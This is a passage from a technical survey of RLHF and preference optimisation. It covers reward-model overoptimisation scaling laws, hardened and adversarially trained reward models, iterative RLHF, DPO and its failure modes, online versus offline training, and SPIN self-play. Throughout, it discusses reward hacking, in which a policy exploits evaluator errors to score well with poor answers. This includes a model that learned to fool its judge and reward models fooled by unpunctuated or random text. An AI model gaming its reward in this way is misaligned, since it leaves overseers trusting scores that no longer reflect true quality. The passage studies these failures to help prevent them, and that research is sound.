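| Anchor policy | 0 | 0.454 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.794 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.525 | 0.818 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.559 | 0.780 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.626 | 0.471 | 86% |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers are left, it can raise the reward further only by replacing good answers with bad ones. The evaluator's score then keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

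Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves in language models. Human judgements on that scale would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which served to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each frozen proxy in two ways. One was RL, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed

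R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for RL.

α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Some later summaries give a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, which is a different curve. With best-of-n, the gold score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. With RL, the factor is e², or about 7.4. The RL formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

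Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline came later. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same divergence. RL used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, which makes KL a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on the training settings. Stopping early can still matter a lot in a run of fixed length, such as Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where the model trained without a penalty learned to fool its judge.

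Random noise alone would not make the curve turn down. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold score rises in proportion to the proxy score. Such noise makes the gold gains smaller than the proxy gains but never turns them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, but a policy can go on to write answers that are much too long.

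Similar curves appear even without a separate reward model. For DPO and related methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence.

However, an imperfect reward does not always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a reward that is too high by the same constant for every answer. Such a reward still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting with it does no harm. The paper also describes curves that improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on whether the errors affect the answers that optimisation favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested this by reversing the ranking of either the best or the worst answers. Reversing the best ones did little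 visible damage at small divergences, but the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. A reward model that could rank only the high-quality answers was enough to guide RL.

### More data, hardened reward models and new rounds

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their rule, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their reasoning is that the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a divergence of K is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K answers, so the smaller of these two numbers limits the gain. Allowing a divergence far above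 log M therefore adds risk but little benefit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to choose between them, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Using 500 times as many comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the rule remains untested for RL.

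Another approach is to attack the reward model before freezing it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses RL to train an adversarial policy whose answers score highly with the target reward model but badly with a second one. In a test with a gold model, this policy found a wrongly ranked pair for every test prompt, while ordinary RL, even when run well past its best point, found one for only 8% of prompts. Some large public reward models gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these failures to the training data and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

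Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used simpler attacks, such as misspelling words, swapping tokens and inserting unrelated sentences. They penalised the reward model during training when such a change raised an answer's score. Against the hardened model, token swaps guided by its gradients still succeeded 65% of the time, down from 95%, and swaps suggested by another language model succeeded 97% of the time.

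Even so, policies trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to the anchor. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, an eight-billion-parameter policy trained against a hardened reward model won 46% of comparisons with one trained against an ordinary reward model and lost 43%. With a stronger KL penalty, it won 46% and lost 40%. Tamber and colleagues also tried a stronger form of hardening, which made the reward model slightly worse than an ordinary one at predicting preferences in held-out data but still produced a better policy. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does not fully predict how well it will withstand optimisation.

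Both methods freeze the reward model before training the final policy, but they first train it to account for some of what a policy might do. This makes it more like a leader than the reward model in standard RLHF is.

Iterative RLHF goes further and lets the evaluator respond. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict its benefit. If k rounds share a total distance d equally and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. A second round would add 0.69βd, but a fourth only 0.29βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a seven-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked much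 better than using only the latest. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve, while policies that built on earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. (Evaluators that update throughout training, as a GAN's does, have had mixed results in language models.)

### Are mode collapse and reward hacking the same failure?

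Mode collapse occurs when a GAN's generator produces only a few kinds of output. In reward hacking, a policy exploits errors in its reward to score well with poor answers. Accounts that treat RLHF as a kind of GAN sometimes describe the two as the same failure.

They share a mechanism, since without a regulariser the best response to a fixed evaluator is to produce only the highest-scoring output. In the example with three outputs, the best discriminator against the current generator gives A the highest score, 1.39. If we froze that discriminator, the generator would end up always producing A.

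In a GAN, the discriminator then updates. Against a generator that always produces A, the best discriminator lowers A's score to 0.47 and raises the scores of B and C without limit, because they now appear only in the real data. If the generator switches entirely to B, B's score falls to 0.26 and A's rises without limit. A generator that fully optimises at every turn therefore keeps jumping from one output to another. The discriminator detects each collapse only after it has happened, so the remedies for cycling also matter here. Another remedy, minibatch discrimination, shows the discriminator a whole batch of outputs so that it can detect repetition. Pfau and Vinyals compare its effect to that of an entropy bonus in RL.

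A frozen reward model makes no such correction. Retraining it on the old comparisons would not help much either, because they contain no judgements of the new answers. For a discriminator, existing data is enough, because the standard for success is the target distribution p and samples from p are available. In RLHF, the standard is what people would think of the answers, which the second-stage objective does not include, so the policy can reach the exact optimum of that objective and still be bad. Each correction to the reward model requires new information from outside the game, so iterative RLHF has to keep collecting preferences.

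Collapse and reward-model exploitation can each occur without the other. A GAN that draws the same flawless face every time has collapsed. A policy can exploit a reward model with thousands of different bad answers. A policy that always gives the same excellent answer has lost all variety, but expected reward does not penalize this. An entropy bonus would restore variety in that case, but it would not stop a reward model from overrating bad answers.

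The distinction is less sharp when the evaluator is too weak, because updating an evaluator helps only if it can represent the correction. Arora and colleagues showed that a small discriminator can miss a lack of variety in the generator's output however long it trains. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiments, small reward models kept receiving accurate feedback on the policy's latest outputs but still failed to correct their errors.

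## Preference data: RLHF and direct preference optimisation

A preference dataset records which of two answers to a prompt x a person chose. Call the chosen answer y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person makes this choice with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards have even odds. If the rewards differ by 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time. Standard RLHF fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, so it minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

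ℓ(r) = −E_D[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where E_D is an average over the comparisons in the dataset.

### Why the reward model is not an adversary

Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. A step of gradient descent on the loss moves the reward model's parameters in the direction

E_D[(1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) (∇r⁺ − ∇r⁻)].

Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss resembles a discriminator's update, since it raises the scores of some answers and lowers the scores of others. However, the answers whose scores it lowers are rejected answers from whatever model produced the dataset, rather than outputs of the current generator. Standard RLHF as a whole does not fit the common objective because the current policy π does not appear in ℓ(r).

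The factor 1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻) is close to zero once the reward model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin. The reward model can therefore have almost nothing left to learn from its data while the policy exploits an answer whose reward is too high.

New comparisons between the policy's own answers would add samples from π to the dataset. But the loss would still raise the score of the answer people prefer in each pair, whereas a discriminator lowers the score of whatever the generator produces.

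### A reward chosen against the policy

Many reward functions can explain a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and they may disagree about answers that the dataset hardly covers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, trace overoptimisation to this uncertainty. Instead of fitting one reward and trusting it, they look for the policy that does best against the least favourable plausible reward. With the signs arranged as in the common objective, their problem is

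min_π max_r E_b[r] − E_π[r] − (1/η) ℓ(r) + β KL(π‖π₀),

where b is a fixed baseline policy and η is a positive weight. This is an exact instance of the common objective. The baseline policy is the target distribution, the preference loss is the evaluator penalty ψ, and the KL divergence from the anchor policy is the generator regulariser.

The evaluator now chooses a reward under which the policy does badly compared with the baseline, subject to a penalty for explaining the comparisons poorly. If people have compared two answers many times, changing the difference between their rewards incurs a large penalty. If nobody has compared an answer with anything, the evaluator can lower its reward without penalty. The KL penalty still has its own hidden opponent, whose limits on changing the reward depend only on β and the anchor, while the explicit evaluator's limits depend on the data.

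The baseline term E_b[r] is needed because the preference loss ℓ(r) depends only on differences in reward. Without it, the evaluator could lower every reward by a million and leave the loss unchanged. The policy does not have to match the baseline distribution b and, as in Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship game, can do better if the comparisons support the improvement.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with N comparisons, the policy's true expected reward falls short of any competing policy's by at most an amount of order 1/√N. The dataset has to cover the competing policy's answers, but it need not cover bad ones. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and lies between 0 and a limit R. The bound contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², which is about 22,000 when R is 5, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the error shrinks as comparisons are added than for estimating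 how many a developer needs.

In this game the policy is chosen before the reward. Choosing the reward first makes it easier to find a practical algorithm, because the policy's best response is then the exponentially tilted anchor. Both orders give the same policy if the set of rewards is compact and, for any two rewards in it, the set contains a reward that is at least as good for the evaluator as the average of the two objectives, whatever the policy. Rewards that are linear in fixed features, with bounded weights, meet these conditions. The rewards that a given neural network can represent usually do not form a convex set, so for language models swapping the order is an approximation.

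### DPO: inverting the best response

As we saw earlier, DPO uses the tilting formula backwards and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

A policy thus determines the reward for which it is optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. We can check this on the earlier example, in which the rewards (2, 1, 0), the anchor (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β = 1 led to the policy (0.529, 0.292, 0.179). The logarithms of the probability ratios are

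log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973, log(0.292/0.3) = −0.027, log(0.179/0.5) = −1.027.

The log-ratios for A and B differ by 1, as their rewards do, and adding log Z = 1.027 to all three log-ratios recovers the rewards (2, 1, 0). These log-ratios are also the amounts that the KL penalty's hidden opponent subtracts from the rewards, as shown earlier.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which becomes

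ℓ_DPO(π) = −E_D[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))].

Dai and Du write that most of the methods in their survey differ mainly in how they handle the partition function and sampling. DPO trains without computing the partition function or sampling new answers, and it needs no separate reward network or RL algorithm. Each comparison requires only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen anchor.

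A drawback of DPO is that its loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose people have compared A with B but never with C. A policy with probabilities (0.053, 0.029, 0.918) for A, B and C has the same ratio of A to B as (0.529, 0.292, 0.179), so its DPO loss is identical, although it produces C 92% of the time. In two-stage RLHF, the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so a shift towards C would lower the training objective unless the reward model gave C a high score. DPO also provides no separate evaluator to score new answers, or answers to prompts that have no comparisons.

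Liu and colleagues give a starker example. The anchor produces answers a, b and c with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a beats b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between a and c, so a policy that gives c, the worst answer, half the time still minimises the loss. A related problem occurs in real training runs, where the probability of the chosen answers often falls because the loss can still improve as long as the probability of the rejected answers falls faster.

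The adversarial objective offers a remedy. When the reward moves first, the policy's best response contributes β log Z, and the baseline contributes −E_b[r]. In terms of the policy, these add up to −β E_b[log(π/π₀)]. Leaving out a constant, the whole game reduces to one loss:

ℓ_DPO(π) + ηβ E_b[−log π(y | x)].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's answers. In the example with one comparison, the policy is (1, 0, 0) if the baseline's answer is a. Changing β in DPO rescales the gradient from each comparison, whereas the supervised term adds a new gradient direction that raises the probability of the baseline's answers. Other researchers had already added such a term as a practical fix. In the derivation, it comes from an adversary that lowers the rewards of answers about which the data give little information.

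In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used the chosen answers as the baseline and trained two models with about seven billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. The chosen answers kept a clearly higher probability than under DPO. The gains in quality were smaller. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers above DPO's in 56% of comparisons for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model, but each test had only 150 examples, so sampling error alone is about four points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model.

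### Caution or exploration

An adversarial reward makes the policy avoid answers that nobody has compared, including any that happen to be excellent. This is sensible when the dataset is fixed. If people can keep comparing new answers, it may be better to try the unfamiliar ones and find out. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, handle both situations by changing one sign. Let

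V(r) = max_π E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

be the highest regularised value that any policy can achieve under reward r. With a fixed dataset, they fit the reward by minimising ℓ(r) + αV(r), which favours rewards that promise little. When new comparisons are available, they minimise ℓ(r) − αV(r), which favours rewards that promise a lot. The positive constant α sets the strength of the effect.

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, and V(r) depends on that constant. Cen and colleagues fix it by requiring the average reward under a chosen calibration distribution b to be zero. V(r) then equals −β E_b[log(π/π₀)], where π is the best policy for r, and DPO's substitution turns the reward-fitting problem into a loss on the policy. The cautious version adds −αβ E_b[log π] to the DPO loss, which is the supervised term again. The exploring version instead adds +αβ E_b[log π], which pushes the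 policy away from the calibration answers.

An example with the anchor (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β = 1 shows how much the sign matters. Suppose A is the calibration answer and α is small. Many comparisons have shown that A is worth 1 more than B, but nobody has compared C, whose reward could be anywhere from 2 below A's to 2 above it. The cautious fit puts C at the bottom of its range, so the rewards are (2, 1, 0) up to an additive constant, and the policy is (0.529, 0.292, 0.179). The exploring fit puts C at the top, which changes the policy to (0.050, 0.028, 0.922). People will then compare C often, and if it is a poor answer, their choices will soon lower its reward.

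Only the cautious version is a game. Cen and colleagues prove that its reward and policy form a saddle point, and show that this version amounts to maximising the worst-case value over all rewards whose preference loss is within some margin of the minimum. The algorithm doesn't need to calculate that margin. In the exploring version, the evaluator and the policy are both optimised towards a high value, so the two steps merge into one joint optimisation with no opponent. People's choices then have to correct the excessive optimism.

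For rewards that are linear in known features, the exploring version's total shortfall over T rounds grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Its practical advantage for language models is less clear. Cen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model for three rounds, with another model supplying new preferences between rounds. Its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2%. Another paper with a similar set-up reported 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2% for DPO, so the exploring version was ahead after the first round but only level after the third. The cautious version had a more visible effect on a set of multiple-choice science questions, where its accuracy held steady while DPO's dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps.

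### The same optimum, but different results

DPO and two-stage RLHF use the same comparisons and the same model of how people choose. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why two-stage RLHF should ever work better. Neither training a reward model nor generating more answers for it to score can add information about people's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of reward model. A global reward model gives a finished answer a single score. A local reward model is a language model, and its score for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. They prove that two-stage RLHF and direct maximum likelihood produce the same policy under three conditions: the global models can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the local ones, both stages reach their exact optimum, and the RL stage uses an entropy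 bonus in place of the KL penalty. The result holds for any number of comparisons, whatever answers they cover.

Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so both find the same function r. Direct training stores r as a policy p_r, which is proportional to exp(r). The RL stage minimises KL(π‖p_r) and can bring it to zero because the language model can represent p_r, so it can recover the same policy. This result extends to DPO and RLHF with an anchor policy if the model can also represent the best possible DPO policy.

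Swamy and colleagues found that practice contradicts the theorem. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and compared offline with online training. They used DPO as the optimiser for both, to rule out differences between RL algorithms. Offline DPO trained directly on people's comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a global reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the best and worst according to the reward model became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

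Extra training steps did not explain the gap between online and offline DPO, since both took the same number of steps from the same starting point. A second pass of offline DPO over the data did not close the gap. A round of online DPO could also improve a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human data. Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence | Result |
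|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own answers is more informative | The reward model supplies the feedback, and it learned from the old comparisons | No new information about people |
| Offline training does not keep the policy close enough to the anchor | Both versions used the same regulariser | The gap remained |
| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both versions used the same optimiser; extra prompts nearly tripled the online data | Almost no further gain |
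| Reward models make better use of varied data | All training pairs came from one model | Online DPO still improved on offline DPO |
| Global reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | Tests on held-out comparisons and best-of-n selection | Supported, but the cause remained unclear |
| The reward is simpler to learn than the policy | Two tasks designed to remove this advantage | The gap almost or entirely disappeared |

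The evidence against the first four explanations is not conclusive. For example, other work has found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closes part of the gap, so regularisation may contribute to it. In a subtler form of the third explanation, redundant data make a problem easier to solve, as extra numbers do in a Sudoku. The additional prompts tested this idea.

To test the fifth explanation, Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint on the same data. Global models predicted held-out human choices best, followed by local models and then the implicit rewards of DPO. The order was the same when the models were used to pick the best of many new summaries. So global reward models are more accurate on new answers, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which also needs explaining.

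The sixth explanation supplies one. To judge a route through a maze, a reward function only has to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. Computer scientists say such problems have a gap between verification and generation. If training finds simple functions from fewer examples, the first stage of RLHF will find a simple reward. The second stage then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set of policies, provided the RL stage is exact and the best policy in the set corresponds to a simple reward.

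DPO's formula converts policies into rewards and back, but the conversion back is harder. Adding up log-probabilities is enough to turn a policy into a reward, while turning a reward into a policy requires solving an RL problem, because the probability of each token depends on every way the answer could continue. The scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens are therefore action values Q(s, a), not rewards. DPO has to learn these more complicated values directly, even though it writes them as a reward.

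Two experiments tested the idea by removing the gap. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which leave hardly any planning for the policy to learn, and online DPO's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a summary written by a person. A model that knew the human summary well enough to calculate this score could copy it, so judging is no easier than writing. Online DPO did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was room to improve. Separately, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, as expected if judging summaries is easier than writing them.

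These tests make the sixth explanation the best supported, at least for summarisation. But the two-word task may also have left the reward model little to rank. The 25 summaries were sampled at a low temperature, which makes outputs similar, so many of the two-word summaries of a post could have been identical. And if the explanation is right, the gap should vanish with enough data, but it remained with the roughly 93,000 comparisons available.

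None of these gains came from an evaluator that responds to the policy. The reward model in online DPO was frozen and scored a single batch of samples. A second network can therefore help without being an adversary, because a score for whole answers is easier to learn than a policy.

### Is RLHF imitation of the chosen answers?

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF is a form of imitation in which the expert is the distribution of chosen answers. They begin with a policy proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)) and choose r to make the chosen answers as likely as possible. Apart from a constant, the loss for one answer is

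−r(x, y⁺) + log Σ_y π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)).

The sum over all answers is the partition function. Xiao and colleagues estimate it from only the two answers in the comparison, giving each a weight of one half. The loss then becomes

−r⁺ + log(exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)) = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

again apart from a constant, which is the Bradley-Terry loss. They read the RL stage as distillation, since it trains a language model to imitate the policy that r defines by minimising KL(π‖π_r).

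The algebra is right, but the estimate of the partition function changes the answer. In the earlier example, the pairs came from q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the person's ideal proportions were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The chosen outputs had the distribution (0.29, 0.36, 0.35), which exact imitation would reproduce. The Bradley-Terry loss instead recovers rewards of log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1. With q as the anchor and β = 1, RLHF then ends at (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), so it produces the worst output, C, much less often than C appears among the chosen outputs. The results differ because the Bradley-Terry loss uses the rejected outputs, while exact imitation of the chosen ones ignores them.

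Xiao and colleagues also ask why supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers works less well than RLHF if both are imitation. They answer that fine-tuning minimises the mode-covering divergence and RLHF the mode-seeking one. This difference may matter for real models. In the example, however, the generator can represent any distribution, so both divergences would lead to the same policy for the same target. The two methods still disagree there because they have different targets.

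Their claim that DPO is a special case of their framework relies on a similar approximation. They treat DPO as estimating the ratio between the distribution of chosen answers and the anchor policy, which requires the rejected answers to be ordinary samples from the anchor. In the example, the rejected answers have the distribution (0.11, 0.24, 0.65), while the anchor is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

Even so, the imitation view led to a useful algorithm. Direct imitation learning, as Xiao and colleagues call it, aims to minimise KL(π‖p), where p is the distribution of chosen answers. As in the image method of Beltran-Velez and colleagues, the ideal reward is log(p/π₀), but no discriminator has to estimate it. The policy's own ratio u = π/π₀ takes the place of the density ratio, and one version of the loss is

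E_D[−u(y⁺) + ½u(y⁻)²].

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. The new method's loss rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer regardless of that gap, and in the experiments that probability fell less than under DPO. The effect was clearest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, DPO lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 38.7%, while the new method raised it to 49.0%. A Mistral model's accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.8% with DPO and rose to 32.2% with the new method, although another method, KTO, reached 36.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's output to the human-chosen summary in 60% of cases, compared with 58% for DPO.

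### Learning from demonstrations and preferences

Language-model developers usually have demonstrations as well as comparisons. They tend to use the demonstrations first, for supervised fine-tuning, and fit a reward only to the comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), learn a reward from the demonstrations too. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely, and they prove that this is equivalent to

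max_r min_π E_p[r] − E_π[r] + β KL(π‖π₀),

where p is the distribution of demonstrations. This is maximum-entropy IRL with an anchor policy in place of the entropy bonus. Unlike in standard RLHF, the current policy's answers do appear in the reward's training loss. Generating answers is slow, so in practice the algorithm makes many reward updates for each new batch of samples.

If the reward can be any function, the best policy for this objective is p itself, just as in supervised fine-tuning. The two methods differ once the reward is limited. Suppose there are three possible answers, the anchor is uniform, and the demonstrations contain only one of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning gives that answer a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2 and β = 1, the IRL version gives it 0.79 and each of the others 0.11, so the model keeps more of what it could do before.

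Li and colleagues also trained models on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On new pairs, the IRL-trained models still gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answer the higher probability. In a broader test, the average score on a public leaderboard rose from 59.5% to 61.0%.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one objective that can use either demonstrations or comparisons. The method learns a policy and a probability distribution over each token's reward. For demonstrations, it makes the observed tokens likely, keeps the rewards close to a prior distribution, and requires each token's reward to agree with the change in action value from that token to the next. For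 comparisons, it also treats rejected answers as negative demonstrations and lowers their probability. The policy and reward networks maximise the same objective, so training is a joint fit rather than a min-max game.

The adversarial objective of Liu and colleagues can combine demonstrations and comparisons in a single game. It differs from the objective of Li and colleagues only by the term −ℓ(r)/η. If the baseline policy is the source of the demonstrations, the evaluator compares the policy's answers with demonstrations and must also fit people's comparisons. A very large η makes the comparisons irrelevant and leaves IRL from demonstrations. As η approaches zero, the reward comes from the comparisons alone, as in standard RLHF. After the substitution used in DPO, the training loss is the DPO loss on the comparisons plus a supervised loss on the demonstrations. The 1/√N guarantee carries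 over only if the comparisons also cover the kinds of answers found in the demonstrations. Otherwise, the data do not determine how much better or worse another answer is than the demonstrations.

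## Self-play: when the opponent is another copy of the model

In self-play, a model trains against a copy of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. For language models, the term refers to two different games. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which resembles a GAN, a model learns to tell an expert's answers from answers written by an earlier copy of itself. In a preference game, which has no discriminator, two copies of a model write answers, and a fixed preference function determines which answer wins.

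### One round of SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN for developers who have demonstrations but no preference data. Let p be the distribution of the expert's answers and πₖ the model after k rounds. The next round has three steps:

1. πₖ writes an answer y′ to each prompt x in the dataset, which already contains an expert's answer y.
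2. A new model π, which starts as a copy of πₖ, trains to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))), where r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/πₖ(y | x)).
3. The trained model becomes πₖ₊₁ and writes the answers for the following round.

This is DPO's loss with the expert's answer as the chosen one, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the previous model as the anchor. It is much closer to a GAN than standard DPO is, because the answers whose scores it lowers come from the latest generator.

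Training the evaluator also produces the next generator, so the generator needs no separate update. With a KL penalty of weight β towards πₖ, the generator's best response to r is the distribution proportional to πₖ exp(r/β), which is π.

Chen and colleagues prove that a round of exact training gives

πₖ₊₁ ∝ πₖ (p/πₖ)^(1/β).

In the example with three outputs, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the first model is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If β = 1, the model equals p after one round. If β = 2, the first round gives (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), and KL(p‖π) falls from 0.50 to 0.11. If β = 0.5, the model overshoots to (0.85, 0.14, 0.01) and the next round returns it to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so exact training alternates between these two models forever. Chen and colleagues also prove that training cannot improve a model that already equals p, but this does not guarantee that training reaches p.

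Supervised fine-tuning has the same target, so SPIN can help only where fine-tuning falls short of it in practice. Chen and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and reused 50,000 of its prompts. Over four rounds of SPIN, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, while more passes of supervised fine-tuning added at most about one point. The first round did about as well as DPO with 62,000 extra comparisons rated by GPT-4, and the second did better. Training longer within the first round did not match the second round, so updating the opponent mattered.

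The paper describes the expert answers as human, but they come from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. SPIN therefore relied on demonstrations from a stronger model, even though it needed no new help from one.

### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, write SPIN as the common objective with one addition, an increasing "link function" g:

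max_r min_π g(E_p[r] − E_π[r]) − ψ(r).

Their general algorithm alternates two stages. The evaluator rₖ maximises this objective against πₖ, minus a penalty for changing too much since the previous round. The policy πₖ₊₁ then maximises E_π[rₖ] − β KL(π‖πₖ). Writing r as a log-ratio merges the two stages into one. The choice of g and ψ determines what training minimises:

| Method | Link g(t) | Evaluator penalty | Distance |
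|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, iterative DPO | −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | Scores between −R and R | KL |
| SPIN with a linear loss | t | Scores between −R and R | Total variation |
| SPIF, their new method | t | Mean squared score on the expert's and the model's answers | Mixed chi-squared |
| SPPO, INPO (preference games) | t | Mean squared score on the model's answers | Mixed chi-squared |

The KL entry needs a separate argument because an increasing g does not change which evaluator gives the widest gap, so the objective as written would again measure total variation. SPIN applies the logistic function to each pair of answers before averaging, which makes log(p/πₖ) the best evaluator. From this, Li and colleagues prove that each round removes at least a fraction 1/β of KL(p‖πₖ) when β is at least one.

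SPIN does not enforce the limit R. With a linear loss, the model could improve its objective forever by making its old answers ever less likely. The logistic loss flattens out, but it still falls as each pair is pushed further apart, even when the model's answer is as good as the expert's. Li and colleagues found that the size of SPIN's gradient started near 10,000 and then fell to about 0.0001.

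Their remedy is the penalty

ψ(r) = (c/2)(E_p[r²] + E_π[r²]).

The best evaluator is then (1/c)(p − π)/(p + π), which lies between −1/c and 1/c. Apart from the factor 1/c, this is the least-squares GAN's discriminator. For the three outputs and c = 1, it gives scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.67. SPIF uses least squares to train the log-ratio towards 1/c on expert answers and −1/c on the model's own, with a small penalty on large log-ratios.

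Merging the two stages is less exact here than in SPIN. SPIN's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between two scores, so the partition function Z cancels. The least-squares loss depends on each score separately, so leaving out log Z changes the problem. A bounded reward also doesn't guarantee small steps. Li and colleagues used c = 2 and β = 0.001, so the target score of ½ corresponds to a log-ratio of 500.

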